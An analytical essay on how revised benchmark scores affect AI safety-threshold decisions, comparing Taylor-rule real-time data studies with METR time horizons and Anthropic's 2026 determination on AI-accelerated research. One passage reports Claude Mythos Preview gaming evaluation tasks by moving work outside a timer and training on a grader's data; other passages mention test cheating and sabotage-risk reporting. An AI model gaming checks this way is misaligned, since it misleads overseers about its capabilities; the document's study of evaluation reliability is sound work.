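| Changes of definition | New values entered as a new vintage | Version numbers and notes | Named versions of the task suite |
| Same models on old and new versions | Not applicable | A selection of models | 14 of 33 models from TH1 to TH1.1 |

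METR's run-level results let outsiders check its conclusions. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the TH1.1 data, got a doubling time of about 4.3 months, close to METR's own estimate. It also found that four growth curves fitted the past equally well but gave very different forecasts. The analyst didn't have all the raw data on human times and so treated those times as exact, which made its uncertainty ranges too narrow.

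Developers keep less detailed records, though some list their changes. Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on Humanity's Last Exam with tools from 53.1% to 53.0% after a better filter found three more cases of cheating. The changelog entry gives both scores, the date and the reason for the change, which is all a forecaster needs to choose between the two scores.

A dated history of changes to a benchmark is more useful than a warning label. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* marks the benchmark as "Flawed" and notes that Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks and substantially upgraded its test setup in February 2026. To compare scores from before and after the upgrade, a reader still needs some models' results on both setups.

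### Withdrawn models, secret questions and cost

Evaluators can't use saved answers to score a withdrawn model on tasks it never attempted. Developers could announce withdrawals early and give evaluators a last period of access. Evaluators could then run the old model on any tasks they had already written for the next version of the benchmark.

Secrecy creates a more serious conflict, because forecasters want to check exactly what changed, but publishing the questions would contaminate the test. Evaluators can publish pass or fail for each numbered item without revealing the questions. They can also publish a cryptographic hash of the private files, a short code that changes if anyone alters those files. An auditor with access to the files could then confirm years later that they were the ones in use on a given date. Statistical offices similarly keep firms' individual returns confidential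 but can recalculate the totals themselves.

Storing model outputs costs very little. If a model used the full limit of one million tokens on each of FrontierMath's 338 remaining problems, the text would take up roughly 1.4 gigabytes, assuming four characters per token. Rerunning models and writing new tasks cost much more. In *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a discussion of the limits of time horizons, one contributor expects building and timing longer tasks to become exponentially harder, until the measure is no longer worth keeping in its original form.

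If evaluators can run only a few models on both the old and new versions of a benchmark, they should choose models from across the range of ability. If METR had rerun only the newest models on TH1.1, it would have missed the drops in weaker models' time horizons.

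## Deciding on a safety threshold before the data are final

Unlike a forecaster, who can wait for corrected data before grading a prediction, a developer usually has to decide how strongly to safeguard a new model from uncorrected scores, because people may be using the model long before anyone corrects them. Many developers have safety thresholds, which are capability levels at which their own policies require stronger safeguards. Central banks also set interest rates using data that may later be revised, and economists have studied how much a decision can depend on the version of the data behind it.

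In 1993, the economist John Taylor proposed a simple rule for the federal funds rate, the short-term interest rate that the US Federal Reserve steers:

recommended rate = 1 + 1.5 × inflation + 0.5 × output gap,

with everything in percent. If inflation is 3% and output is 2% below trend, the rule gives 1 + 4.5 − 1 = 4.5%. The rule became influential partly because it matched the Federal Reserve's actual decisions since 1987 surprisingly well. But Taylor had made that comparison with revised data.

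Orphanides (1997), in *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, recalculated the rule's recommendation for each quarter from 1987 to 1992 using only what the Federal Reserve's staff knew or forecast at the time, and compared the results with the rule's recommendations on data from November 1994. The differences had a standard deviation of 0.58 percentage points, and the largest was almost two points. These are large differences for an interest rate whose actual quarterly changes had a standard deviation of 0.54 points. (The figures are from the working paper, not the version a journal published in 2001.)

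Revised data can also lead people to misread the reason for a past decision. On revised data, the actual interest rate in 1992 was below the rule's recommendation, and some observers thought the Federal Reserve had kept it low because of strains in the financial system. But the recovery looked weaker in the data available at the time, which put the recommendation below the actual rate, so there was no unusually low rate to explain.

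Waiting a year would not have settled the recommendation for a quarter. Its changes over the next four quarters had a standard deviation of 0.67 points and were as large as 1.7 points.

### The dispute over the 1970s

Orphanides (2002) later used the same approach in *Monetary-Policy Rules and the Great Inflation* to explain the high American inflation of the 1970s, this time with unemployment in place of the output gap. With revised data, the rule implied higher interest rates than the Federal Reserve had set, but the rates it implied with the data available at the time were close to the actual ones.

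Two errors caused the difference. Staff forecasts of inflation were about one percentage point too low on average, and estimates of the natural rate of unemployment, below which inflation tends to rise, were more than a point too low. Under this rule, each one-point error has the same effect as raising the inflation target by three points. Orphanides concluded that officials had followed a rule that economists would still consider good, and that the results were disastrous.

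Other economists object that the answer depends on which real-time data officials trusted. Orphanides's earlier work had used output gaps published by the President's Council of Economic Advisers. Taylor considered those figures politicized and thought serious analysts had ignored them. In *Taylor Rules and the Great Inflation*, Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell (2009) compared several estimates that use only data available at the time. The table gives their output gaps for the depth of the 1975 recession. The last column shows half of each gap, which is the amount the gap contributes to the interest rate Taylor's rule recommends.

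| Estimate for 1975 | Output gap (%) | Effect on recommended rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Economic Advisers | −16.2 | −8.1 |
| Straight-line trend | −10.8 | −5.4 |
| Calculated from unemployment | −10.2 | −5.1 |
| Hodrick-Prescott filter | −5.9 | −3.0 |
| Later revised estimate | −5.0 | −2.5 |

The choice between real-time estimates changes the rule's recommended interest rate by up to five percentage points. The Hodrick-Prescott filter is a poor guide to what officials believed, because nobody had it until the 1980s. But straight-line trends were common in the 1970s and agree well with published research on unemployment from those years. They generally produce higher recommended rates than the Federal Reserve set, so Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell concluded that policy was too loose even judged by the data available at the time.

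In *Falling Behind the Curve*, Levin and Taylor (2008) point out that expectations of long-run inflation rose fastest in the late 1960s and late 1970s, when errors in estimates of the output gap were not especially large. They put more blame on stop-start policy, in which officials raised interest rates late and then lowered them before inflation had come down.

There is much stronger evidence that data revisions can change a rule's recommendation than that they caused the inflation. The dispute is hard to resolve partly because no record survives of an official Federal Reserve estimate of the output gap from those years. A developer can avoid that problem by recording which scores it relied on.

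### When to act on an uncertain score

A developer can make two mistakes at a safety threshold. It can add safeguards that the model doesn't need, which is a false alarm, or leave out safeguards that it does need, which is a miss. Let p be the probability that the model's true capability is above the threshold. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C(false alarm), and the expected cost of not acting is p × C(miss). Acting is the cheaper choice when

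(1 − p) × C(false alarm) < p × C(miss),

which rearranges to

p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss)).

Both costs are relative to making the right decision, so they exclude the money spent on safeguards that a model needs. The developer would have to spend that anyway.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a policy requires stronger safeguards at a 50% time horizon of 16 hours, and the first estimate for a new model is 12 hours. Take the typical error to be 0.42 on a logarithmic scale, the size of METR's revisions when it changed its tasks. If revisions follow a normal distribution centered on zero, the probability that the true horizon is above 16 hours is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds

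ln(16/12) / 0.42 ≈ 0.68,

which is about 25%. If a miss is nine times as costly as a false alarm, the developer should act at any probability above 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. It should therefore add the safeguards, although the model is probably below the threshold.

The lowest estimate at which the developer should act is the one that makes the probability exactly 10%:

16 × e^(−1.28 × 0.42) ≈ 9.3 hours.

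The table shows how this trigger depends on the costs and on the accuracy of the estimate.

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Act above this probability | Trigger if the error is 0.42 | Trigger if the error is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 16.0 hours | 16.0 hours |
| 3 times | 25% | 12.1 hours | 14.0 hours |
| 9 times | 10% | 9.3 hours | 12.4 hours |
| 99 times | 1% | 6.0 hours | 10.0 hours |

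Better measurement moves the trigger closer to the threshold, which reduces false alarms. If a false alarm and a missed crossing are equally harmful, the trigger stays at 16 hours however noisy the estimate is.

Orphanides argued that central banks should rely less on quantities they can't measure well, such as the gap between actual and full employment. Interest rates can do harm by being too high or too low, so noise in the data is a reason to respond less strongly. Safety thresholds differ when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, because noise is then a reason to act sooner.

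The example assumes that revisions average zero. For the five stronger models in METR's comparison, revisions averaged +0.20 on the logarithmic scale, with a spread of only 0.15. Using those figures gives a probability of 29% and a trigger of 10.8 hours, so the decision stays the same. The example also assumes that the revised value is correct, although both versions may share an error, such as exaggerated human completion times.

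Ignoring the developer's expectations from before the test matters more. If the trend across earlier models had predicted a horizon of 8 hours, with the same uncertainty as the test result, the best estimate would be about 9.8 hours. The probability of exceeding 16 hours would fall to 5%, and the developer should not act. Readers should normally adjust a noisy score this way. But the adjustment assumes that the new model is on the old trend, and a safety threshold matters most when a model has jumped ahead of that trend.

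The ratio of harms is the weakest part of the calculation. Nobody has measured the harm from a miss, and the formula assigns the same danger to a model just above the threshold as to one far above it. Choosing a ratio before testing is still useful, because a developer who chooses one afterward can justify almost any decision.

### Ruling a capability out and showing that it is present

If any model with a certain capability would pass a test, then failing it is good evidence that a model lacks the capability, but passing may show very little. To show that a model has the capability, evaluators need a test that only models with the capability can pass.

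Anthropic used a test of the first kind in its biology evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had to predict and design biological sequences from a small amount of data, a skill Anthropic considers "necessary but insufficient" for designing dangerous new ones. On both parts of the test, the model did better than three quarters of the human participants but not as well as the best. This result doesn't establish that the model could help someone make a new weapon.

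An invented example shows how much a test result can mean. Suppose that before a test, there is a 20% chance that a model has some capability. Models with the capability fail the test 5% of the time, and models without it fail 60% of the time. After a failure, the chance that the model has the capability is

(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 2%.

The test is good at ruling the capability out, but a model that passes has only a 37% chance of having it.

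Now suppose the answer key has faults, so that models with the capability fail 40% of the time and models without it fail 75% of the time. A model that fails still has a 12% chance of having the capability, which is above the 10% cutoff in the earlier example. Evaluators who didn't know about the faults would calculate a 2% chance and go ahead without the safeguards.

Contamination causes the opposite mistake. If models without the capability fail a contaminated test only 20% of the time, a pass should raise the probability that a model has the capability from 20% to 23%, but evaluators who didn't know about the contamination would raise it to 37%. If the test is saturated and every model passes, the probability stays at 20%.

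| Problem | Effect on the score | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty items that reject correct answers | Too low | Ruling out a capability the model has |
| Weak test setup | Too low | Ruling out a capability the model has |
| Contamination, or cheating on the test | Too high | Reporting a capability the model lacks |
| Saturation | Close to the maximum | Losing the ability to rule anything out |

Anthropic's biology evaluations are designed mainly to avoid scores that are too low. Staff ran the automated tests on several versions of Claude Mythos Preview, including one without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and reported the highest score on each test. Because of the winner's curse, the highest score tends to be too high. This bias would be a fault in a ranking, but it is reasonable in a test meant to rule out a danger, because it makes misses less likely, though it also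 makes false alarms more likely.

The slowest tests had to start before the model was finished. Anthropic ran its expert reviews and its trials with human participants on an earlier version, then used automated tests to check that that version's abilities were similar to the final model's. The results of the reviews and trials were in effect early estimates for the final model.

### Research tasks that no longer rule anything out

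Anthropic had long used a set of automated research tasks to rule out that a model could substantially speed up AI research. A model that failed them probably lacked skills needed for that work. Claude Mythos Preview did so well on the tasks that they could no longer be used to rule this out, and Anthropic did not use them in its decision.

For some tasks, Anthropic had estimated the score that corresponds to a given amount of skilled human work. The table shows the three tasks with a level set at 40 hours.

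| Task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | 40-hour level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a low-level program run faster | 252× | 190× | 399× | 300× |
| Forecasting a time series (error; lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 | below 5.3 |
| Writing a compiler (complex tests passed) | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% | 90% |

Mythos Preview reached the lower levels on all three tasks and the 40-hour level on all but the compiler task. One missed target is weak evidence that a model can't speed up research.

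The first row also shows how a weak test setup could have led evaluators to conclude that a model lacked an ability it had. With the standard software around the model, Opus 4.6 made the program run 190 times as fast, just below the level Anthropic equates with eight hours of human work. With an experimental setup, it made the program run 427 times as fast, well above the 40-hour level.

Anthropic found another fault in its setup while testing Mythos Preview. A bug had limited models to a context of 200,000 tokens, the amount of text they can work with at once, even if they could handle a million. Such a limit would be expected only to lower scores, so it cast doubt on earlier conclusions that a model lacked a capability. Anthropic still had Opus 4.6, so it could run the model again. It replaced the model's scores in the table and reported that its earlier decisions did not change. The new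 system card gives only the updated scores, so a reader has to check the old one to see how large the revision was.

The same tasks also had errors that raised scores. In one, which was to speed up the training of a language model, Mythos Preview moved the work into a function the timer didn't cover. In the forecasting task, it found the data the grader used and trained its forecasting model on them. Anthropic excluded the runs it had flagged as invalid, and staff checked every top-scoring run by hand.

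Once the tasks were saturated, Anthropic relied more on evidence that is harder to check, including staff experience with the model, a survey of 18 employees and the pace of the company's own progress. Anthropic called the trends "highly noisy and backward-looking" and the staff reports "inherently subjective". It concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross its threshold for automated research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

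### Margins and re-testing in developers' policies

Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, included a "6x scaling buffer", a safety margin expressed as growth in the scale of training. In a review of how well it had followed the policy, Anthropic (2026) found that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin, and that its methods couldn't predict the margin with confidence. It had relied instead on observation and rough predictions. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step.

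According to the same review, Anthropic finished one round of re-testing three days after the three-month limit. It extended the limit to six months so that staff would not have to rush. The extra time may well have made each result more accurate, but it also meant that the company could be relying on older results.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company keep its existing safeguards if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, a phrase that leaves room for judgment. If the company upgraded the safeguards, it had to test the model again at the same time to confirm that the model didn't need even stronger ones.

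The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer specifies which tests decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic says it can't give that detail in advance and instead requires a strong argument for safety. The policy states no error margins for its thresholds. This approach avoids attaching a precise cutoff to an unreliable score, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a new result should have changed a decision.

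In its 2026 policy, Anthropic commits to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and to reviewing some decisions to use models internally in light of new information. It must also publish an analysis between reports when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks. A corrected score for a model already released doesn't by itself require such an analysis, so the correction could wait for the next regular report.

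Outside review can expose weak evidence even when the decision was right. METR examined Anthropic's February 2026 argument that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. It found the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic drew too much from a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that appeared later, including its own tests of the model. As with interest rates in the 1970s, judging whether a decision was justified at the time is separate from judging whether later data support it.

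OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas in which new capabilities could create risks of severe harm, and according to OpenAI (2026), it was still the foundation of the company's approach in May 2026. That August, OpenAI applied it to very early results. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from expert assessments and tests run over the previous few days. It did not claim to have shown that the capabilities were present.

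### Whether to act on provisional scores

The main argument against acting on provisional scores is that most alarms may be false. If the cutoff is a 10% chance that a model needs extra safeguards, nine out of ten models right at the cutoff would not need them. Those safeguards cost money and can block legitimate work. For example, filters on dangerous biology questions can hinder ordinary researchers, and Anthropic exempts some trusted users from them. Delaying a model also may not make the world safer. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

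False alarms can also make people less likely to believe later warnings, and the decision rule can count this as part of the harm from a false alarm. If lost credibility triples that harm in the 16-hour example, a miss is only three times as harmful as a false alarm, and the cutoff rises to 25%. The probability for the 12-hour model is just below that, so the developer should wait.

On the other hand, the data may never become final. Orphanides found that recommended interest rates were still changing after a year, and an AI model may have several successors by then. FrontierMath's scores were far too low for well over a year before Epoch AI corrected them. A later correction also can't undo some kinds of harm. If thieves copy a model's weights, the developer can't get them back.

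A developer can sometimes avoid having to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold by applying the safeguards either way. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview could significantly help people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons, and it applied its strong filters anyway, so an error in the score matters much less. When Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out one of its research thresholds, it promised a report on sabotage risks for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. This approach works best for precautions that impose little burden, and would be a poor way to decide whether to withhold a model altogether.

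For more expensive measures, a reasonable compromise is to act provisionally and set a date for review. Suppose the loss from a false alarm in the 16-hour example comes from a year of unnecessary safeguards, and better tests could settle the question in three months. That loss then falls to a quarter. If a miss could do all its damage within those three months, the loss from a miss stays the same, and the cutoff falls from 10% to 0.25 / 9.25, or about 2.7%. If both losses build up steadily over the year, they shrink by the same proportion and the cutoff doesn't change. The case for provisional action is therefore strongest when the safeguards are easy to remove and the possible harm is permanent.

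A review date is little use unless the developer also records which version of the scores it used, what evidence would change the decision, and what happens if the review is late. If the safeguards stay in place until the review is complete, they won't lapse because of a missed deadline. Levin and Taylor describe stop-start policies in which officials reversed course when higher interest rates became painful, before inflation had returned to its earlier level. A developer losing customers because of its safeguards will be under similar pressure to drop them early.

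The developer could remove the safeguards even if the estimate doesn't fall. If better tests again put the model's horizon at 12 hours but cut the error from 0.42 to 0.2, the probability that the true horizon is above 16 hours falls from 25% to about 7.5%. That is below the original 10% cutoff, which still applies if the developer still considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm.

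## A threshold on the pace of progress: Anthropic in 2026

One of Anthropic's safety thresholds concerns how fast AI is improving, whereas most safety thresholds concern what a model can do. Anthropic has to judge whether it has been crossed from the slope of a trend, which is harder to estimate than a single score. In November 2026, the company announced that it had crossed this threshold, after months of estimates just below it.

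The threshold is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, and concerns the automation of AI research. Anthropic can cross it by having models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It can also cross it through "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities. The comparison is both with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest rate it has seen, over at least three model generations, without such help.
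- It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that continuing the trend "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration".

Doubling the pace of progress means making two years' progress in one. Suppose computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold improvement. At double the pace, a year's improvement would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

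To apply this test, someone has to measure a current rate and a baseline rate, divide one by the other, and work out the cause of any increase.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), from the spring, had looser wording. It compared progress only with the rate expected without AI, and required only that the trend "could lead to" more acceleration. Under that version, Anthropic could have crossed the threshold while progress was steady or slowing, if it thought progress would have been half as fast without AI. The July version excludes this case because a steady trend may stay steady. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and acknowledges that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

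### What the policy requires

Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the company's original policy promised a pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. The current policy instead lists measures that Anthropic plans to take on its own, including ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development work, systematic tests of its models' behavior, and public reports on all of these with outside review. It recommends stronger measures, such as security against the most capable states, for the whole industry, but Anthropic doesn't commit to following them alone.

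Anthropic promises to delay development in some circumstances. If it has, or is about to have, a model past the threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained before it continues development. If all the competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic must match their level of protection.

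The policy also requires Anthropic to share more evidence with outsiders when one of its regular risk reports covers a model past the threshold and the public version leaves out too much for a reader to judge the risk. Anthropic must then give at least one outside reviewer a version with only legally necessary redactions, and ask for public comments within 30 days.

### From "not met" to "met"

In April, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold, and attributed the model's above-trend gains to factors other than AI-accelerated research.

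Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, which gave different impressions. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

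The public estimates then rose quickly. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) lists at least 1.5 in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about 1.7 in a later system card for a Claude Haiku model, and about 1.9 in METR's November report. The last increase came from adding models that Anthropic had not released.

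In early November, Anthropic told potential investors in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on November 5, and the next day Ajeya Cotra argued that Anthropic had already crossed it. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

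Anthropic amended its prospectus again on November 10. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company had now determined that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what current models had done. Zinner points out that both November documents can be right, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

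### METR's assessment

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is a broader claim because it is not limited to well-specified tasks.

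The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's index of benchmark scores. Since October 2025 it has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the ratio was 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

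METR also relied on evidence that it could not publish. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions covered intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR warned that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain about it.

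### How a small revision could cross the line

Each re-estimate of the AECI can change the baseline as well as the current rate. In a LessWrong thread, *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) puts the recent trend on METR's chart at 29 points a year. A ratio of 1.9 then implies a baseline of about 15.3 points a year. If a revision cut the baseline by just over 5%, to below 14.5, the ratio would pass 2 without any change in how fast Anthropic's models are improving now.

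Changing a few old scores by one or two points could produce a change of that size. A simple illustration uses two straight lines. The first runs from the March 2024 score to the October 2025 score and rises 24.2 points in 19 months. The second runs from there to the October 2026 score and rises 29 points in a year.

| Revision | Baseline (points a year) | Current rate (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
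| None | 15.3 | 29.0 | 1.90 |
| March 2024 score rises by 1.5 | 14.3 | 29.0 | 2.03 |
| October 2025 score falls by 1 | 14.6 | 30.0 | 2.05 |
| October 2026 score falls by 1.5 | 15.3 | 27.5 | 1.80 |

Changing the score where the lines meet has the largest effect, because lowering it makes the old pace slower and the new pace faster. These revisions are small for an index whose recent scores have margins of error of about four points. METR fitted its lines through several models, so a change to one score would matter less than it does here. But a revision that moved the scores of several early models together could have the same effect.

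Combining two versions of the index could also produce a ratio above 2. In the spring, Anthropic measured its old trend at 13.6 points a year. Dividing 29 by 13.6 gives 2.13, but this ratio is meaningless because the two rates come from different versions and may cover different models.

The policy's choice of the fastest earlier period adds a bias in the other direction. Suppose progress was really 15 points a year in each of two earlier periods, and luck raised or lowered each measurement by two points with equal probability. The faster of the two measured rates will be 17 in three cases out of four, and 13 in the fourth. If progress then truly doubles to 30 points a year, the average measured ratio will be

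0.75 × (30/17) + 0.25 × (30/13) ≈ 1.9.

This is the winner's curse applied to the baseline, and it makes a real doubling look slightly smaller than it is. METR used a fixed baseline period, so its figure of 1.9 doesn't necessarily have this bias, but anyone who applies the policy literally should allow for it.

The confidence interval shows where Anthropic stands better than the single figure 1.9. If 1.9 is the median and the errors above it follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2. A company that considers missing a threshold crossing much more harmful than a false alarm should act at a probability well below 40%.

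### Whether AI caused the acceleration

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and called this judgment substantially uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025. Most of METR's reasons are in the redacted evidence.

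Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, accepts the attribution and works out how much AI would have to help. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. The policy's example of an 81-fold yearly improvement shows the first step of this calculation. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold (3³) instead of threefold, so progress on algorithms must be three times as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three times as fast.

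Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labor and experiments matter equally, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labor, so making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labor. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Allowing for that, Cotra estimates that AI may now have to make researchers about ten times as fast to speed up progress that much. She notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times.

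The agreement between 10 and 12 is only weak support, because other reasonable assumptions would have given a very different number. Staff estimates are also hard to trust. When Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain in the spring, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered even a speedup of that size very unlikely. Kwa (2026), also of METR, later used the amount of code merged instead. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, which under standard economic assumptions implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it.

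By Cotra's argument, anyone who finds a roughly tenfold speedup of researchers implausible also has a reason to doubt that AI caused the whole doubling.

The blogger nostalgebraist suggests another cause. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), posted after METR's report, the blogger points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change then, but their pace of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. The same advance in training, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, may have reached Anthropic later.

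This explanation fits METR's finding about training compute, because a company can get more from reinforcement learning without increasing its total computing power any faster than before. Later data could help test it. After a one-time change in method, Anthropic's models should improve at a steady new pace, whereas automation should make them improve faster and faster as they get better at research. If OpenAI's models also sped up a second time, Anthropic's late change in method could not be the whole explanation.

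The shape of the trend is also uncertain. The public models alone are still consistent with the earlier interpretation of a single jump at Mythos Preview, but Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased models rule it out. However, dprkay found that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace also fits METR's data quite well, which would mean that Anthropic's pace has not yet doubled.

### Where the wording decides the answer

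Even people who accepted METR's figures could disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times the old pace, so AI would have multiplied the pace by only about 1.7 (2 / 1.2). The policy also requires a doubling relative to the pace expected without AI, so Anthropic would not cross the threshold on these figures. If AI still accounted for 80% of the increase, overall progress would have to be about 2.7 times as fast as before to meet that requirement.

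This calculation takes a rough guess literally, and progress without AI might have slowed as ideas became harder to find. The calculation also seems stricter than the second condition, which only requires automation to be a plausible and substantial part of the cause. Anthropic could remove the conflict by stating what share of the increase must come from AI.

The policy also refers to "the pace of AI progress" without specifying whose progress counts. The ratio is 1.9 with Anthropic's models alone and 1.4 with every developer's models, and only the first figure is close to the threshold. Data can't settle which to use, because the choice depends on the threshold's purpose. A company worried that its AI research is accelerating itself should look at its own models, while one worried that the world will run out of time to prepare should look at the whole industry.

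The July change from "could lead" to "seems likely to lead" also matters. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the doubling rules out the strongest claims that a compute shortage will hold back AI-driven research, because labor has sped up progress without faster growth in compute. But Davidson still considers a later bottleneck plausible, and thinks the evidence on whether progress will keep accelerating "could go either way". That view would satisfy the April wording but not clearly the July wording.

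The words "observe or expect" allowed Anthropic to announce in November that it had met the threshold even though its newest model had not. Anthropic must arrange a full outside review when a risk report covers a model past the threshold. But because the same wording let it base its determination on its overall pace and on future models, it is unclear whether any model it has already built counts as past the threshold.

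### A test that the company applies to itself

Anthropic chooses the benchmarks, runs the tests, owns the unreleased models and decides whether it has crossed the threshold. Critics object to this arrangement. For example, the public and private versions of the August risk report did not formally contradict each other, but a reader of the public version could not tell how close Anthropic thought it was to the threshold.

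METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low. But the review found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, almost four months before the company's announcement. At twice the old pace, four months brings about as much progress as eight months did before.

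The outside assessment also had limits. METR took no payment, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information without METR's consent. Bot Mutiny reports that partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

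There is evidence on the other side. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, so its conclusion probably does not just reflect what it already believed. Anthropic let outsiders see data that AI companies normally keep secret, and it announced that it had met the threshold, although a ratio of 1.9 would have let it keep saying that it had not. Anthropic's earlier caution about the cause was also reasonable, since METR agrees that other factors probably contributed in late 2025. But none of this lets an outsider check the estimate, and Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report and the company's other evidence, by subpoena if necessary.

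### Judging a rate in real time

Analysts can detect a doubling of the pace within months, but they can't tell in time whether progress is slightly above or below double. Progress at 2.1 times the baseline pace adds about three more AECI points a year than progress at 1.9 times. The difference between two recent scores is uncertain by about 5.7 points, so the gap would take nearly two years to exceed the margin of error.

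Anthropic counts expected progress, which avoids some of this delay, and evaluators can check its forecast against later data as they would any other. On METR's baseline, a doubled pace would add about 31 points in the year after the announcement, compared with about 15 at the old pace. But saturated benchmarks may not show such a large gain, so evaluators would need harder tests whose scores can be compared with the old ones.

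One alternative is a threshold on the level of a capability, like the policy's other test, which is whether models could replace the company's research staff. It requires neither a baseline nor an explanation of what caused a trend, but it may be triggered too late. Reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before research was fully automated. Intermediate levels would help, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

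Another option is to require agreement between several indicators, such as benchmark trends, the rate at which algorithms improve, and experiments that time researchers with and without AI. Suppose each of three indicators wrongly signals a crossing 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two of them do so is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ ≈ 10%.

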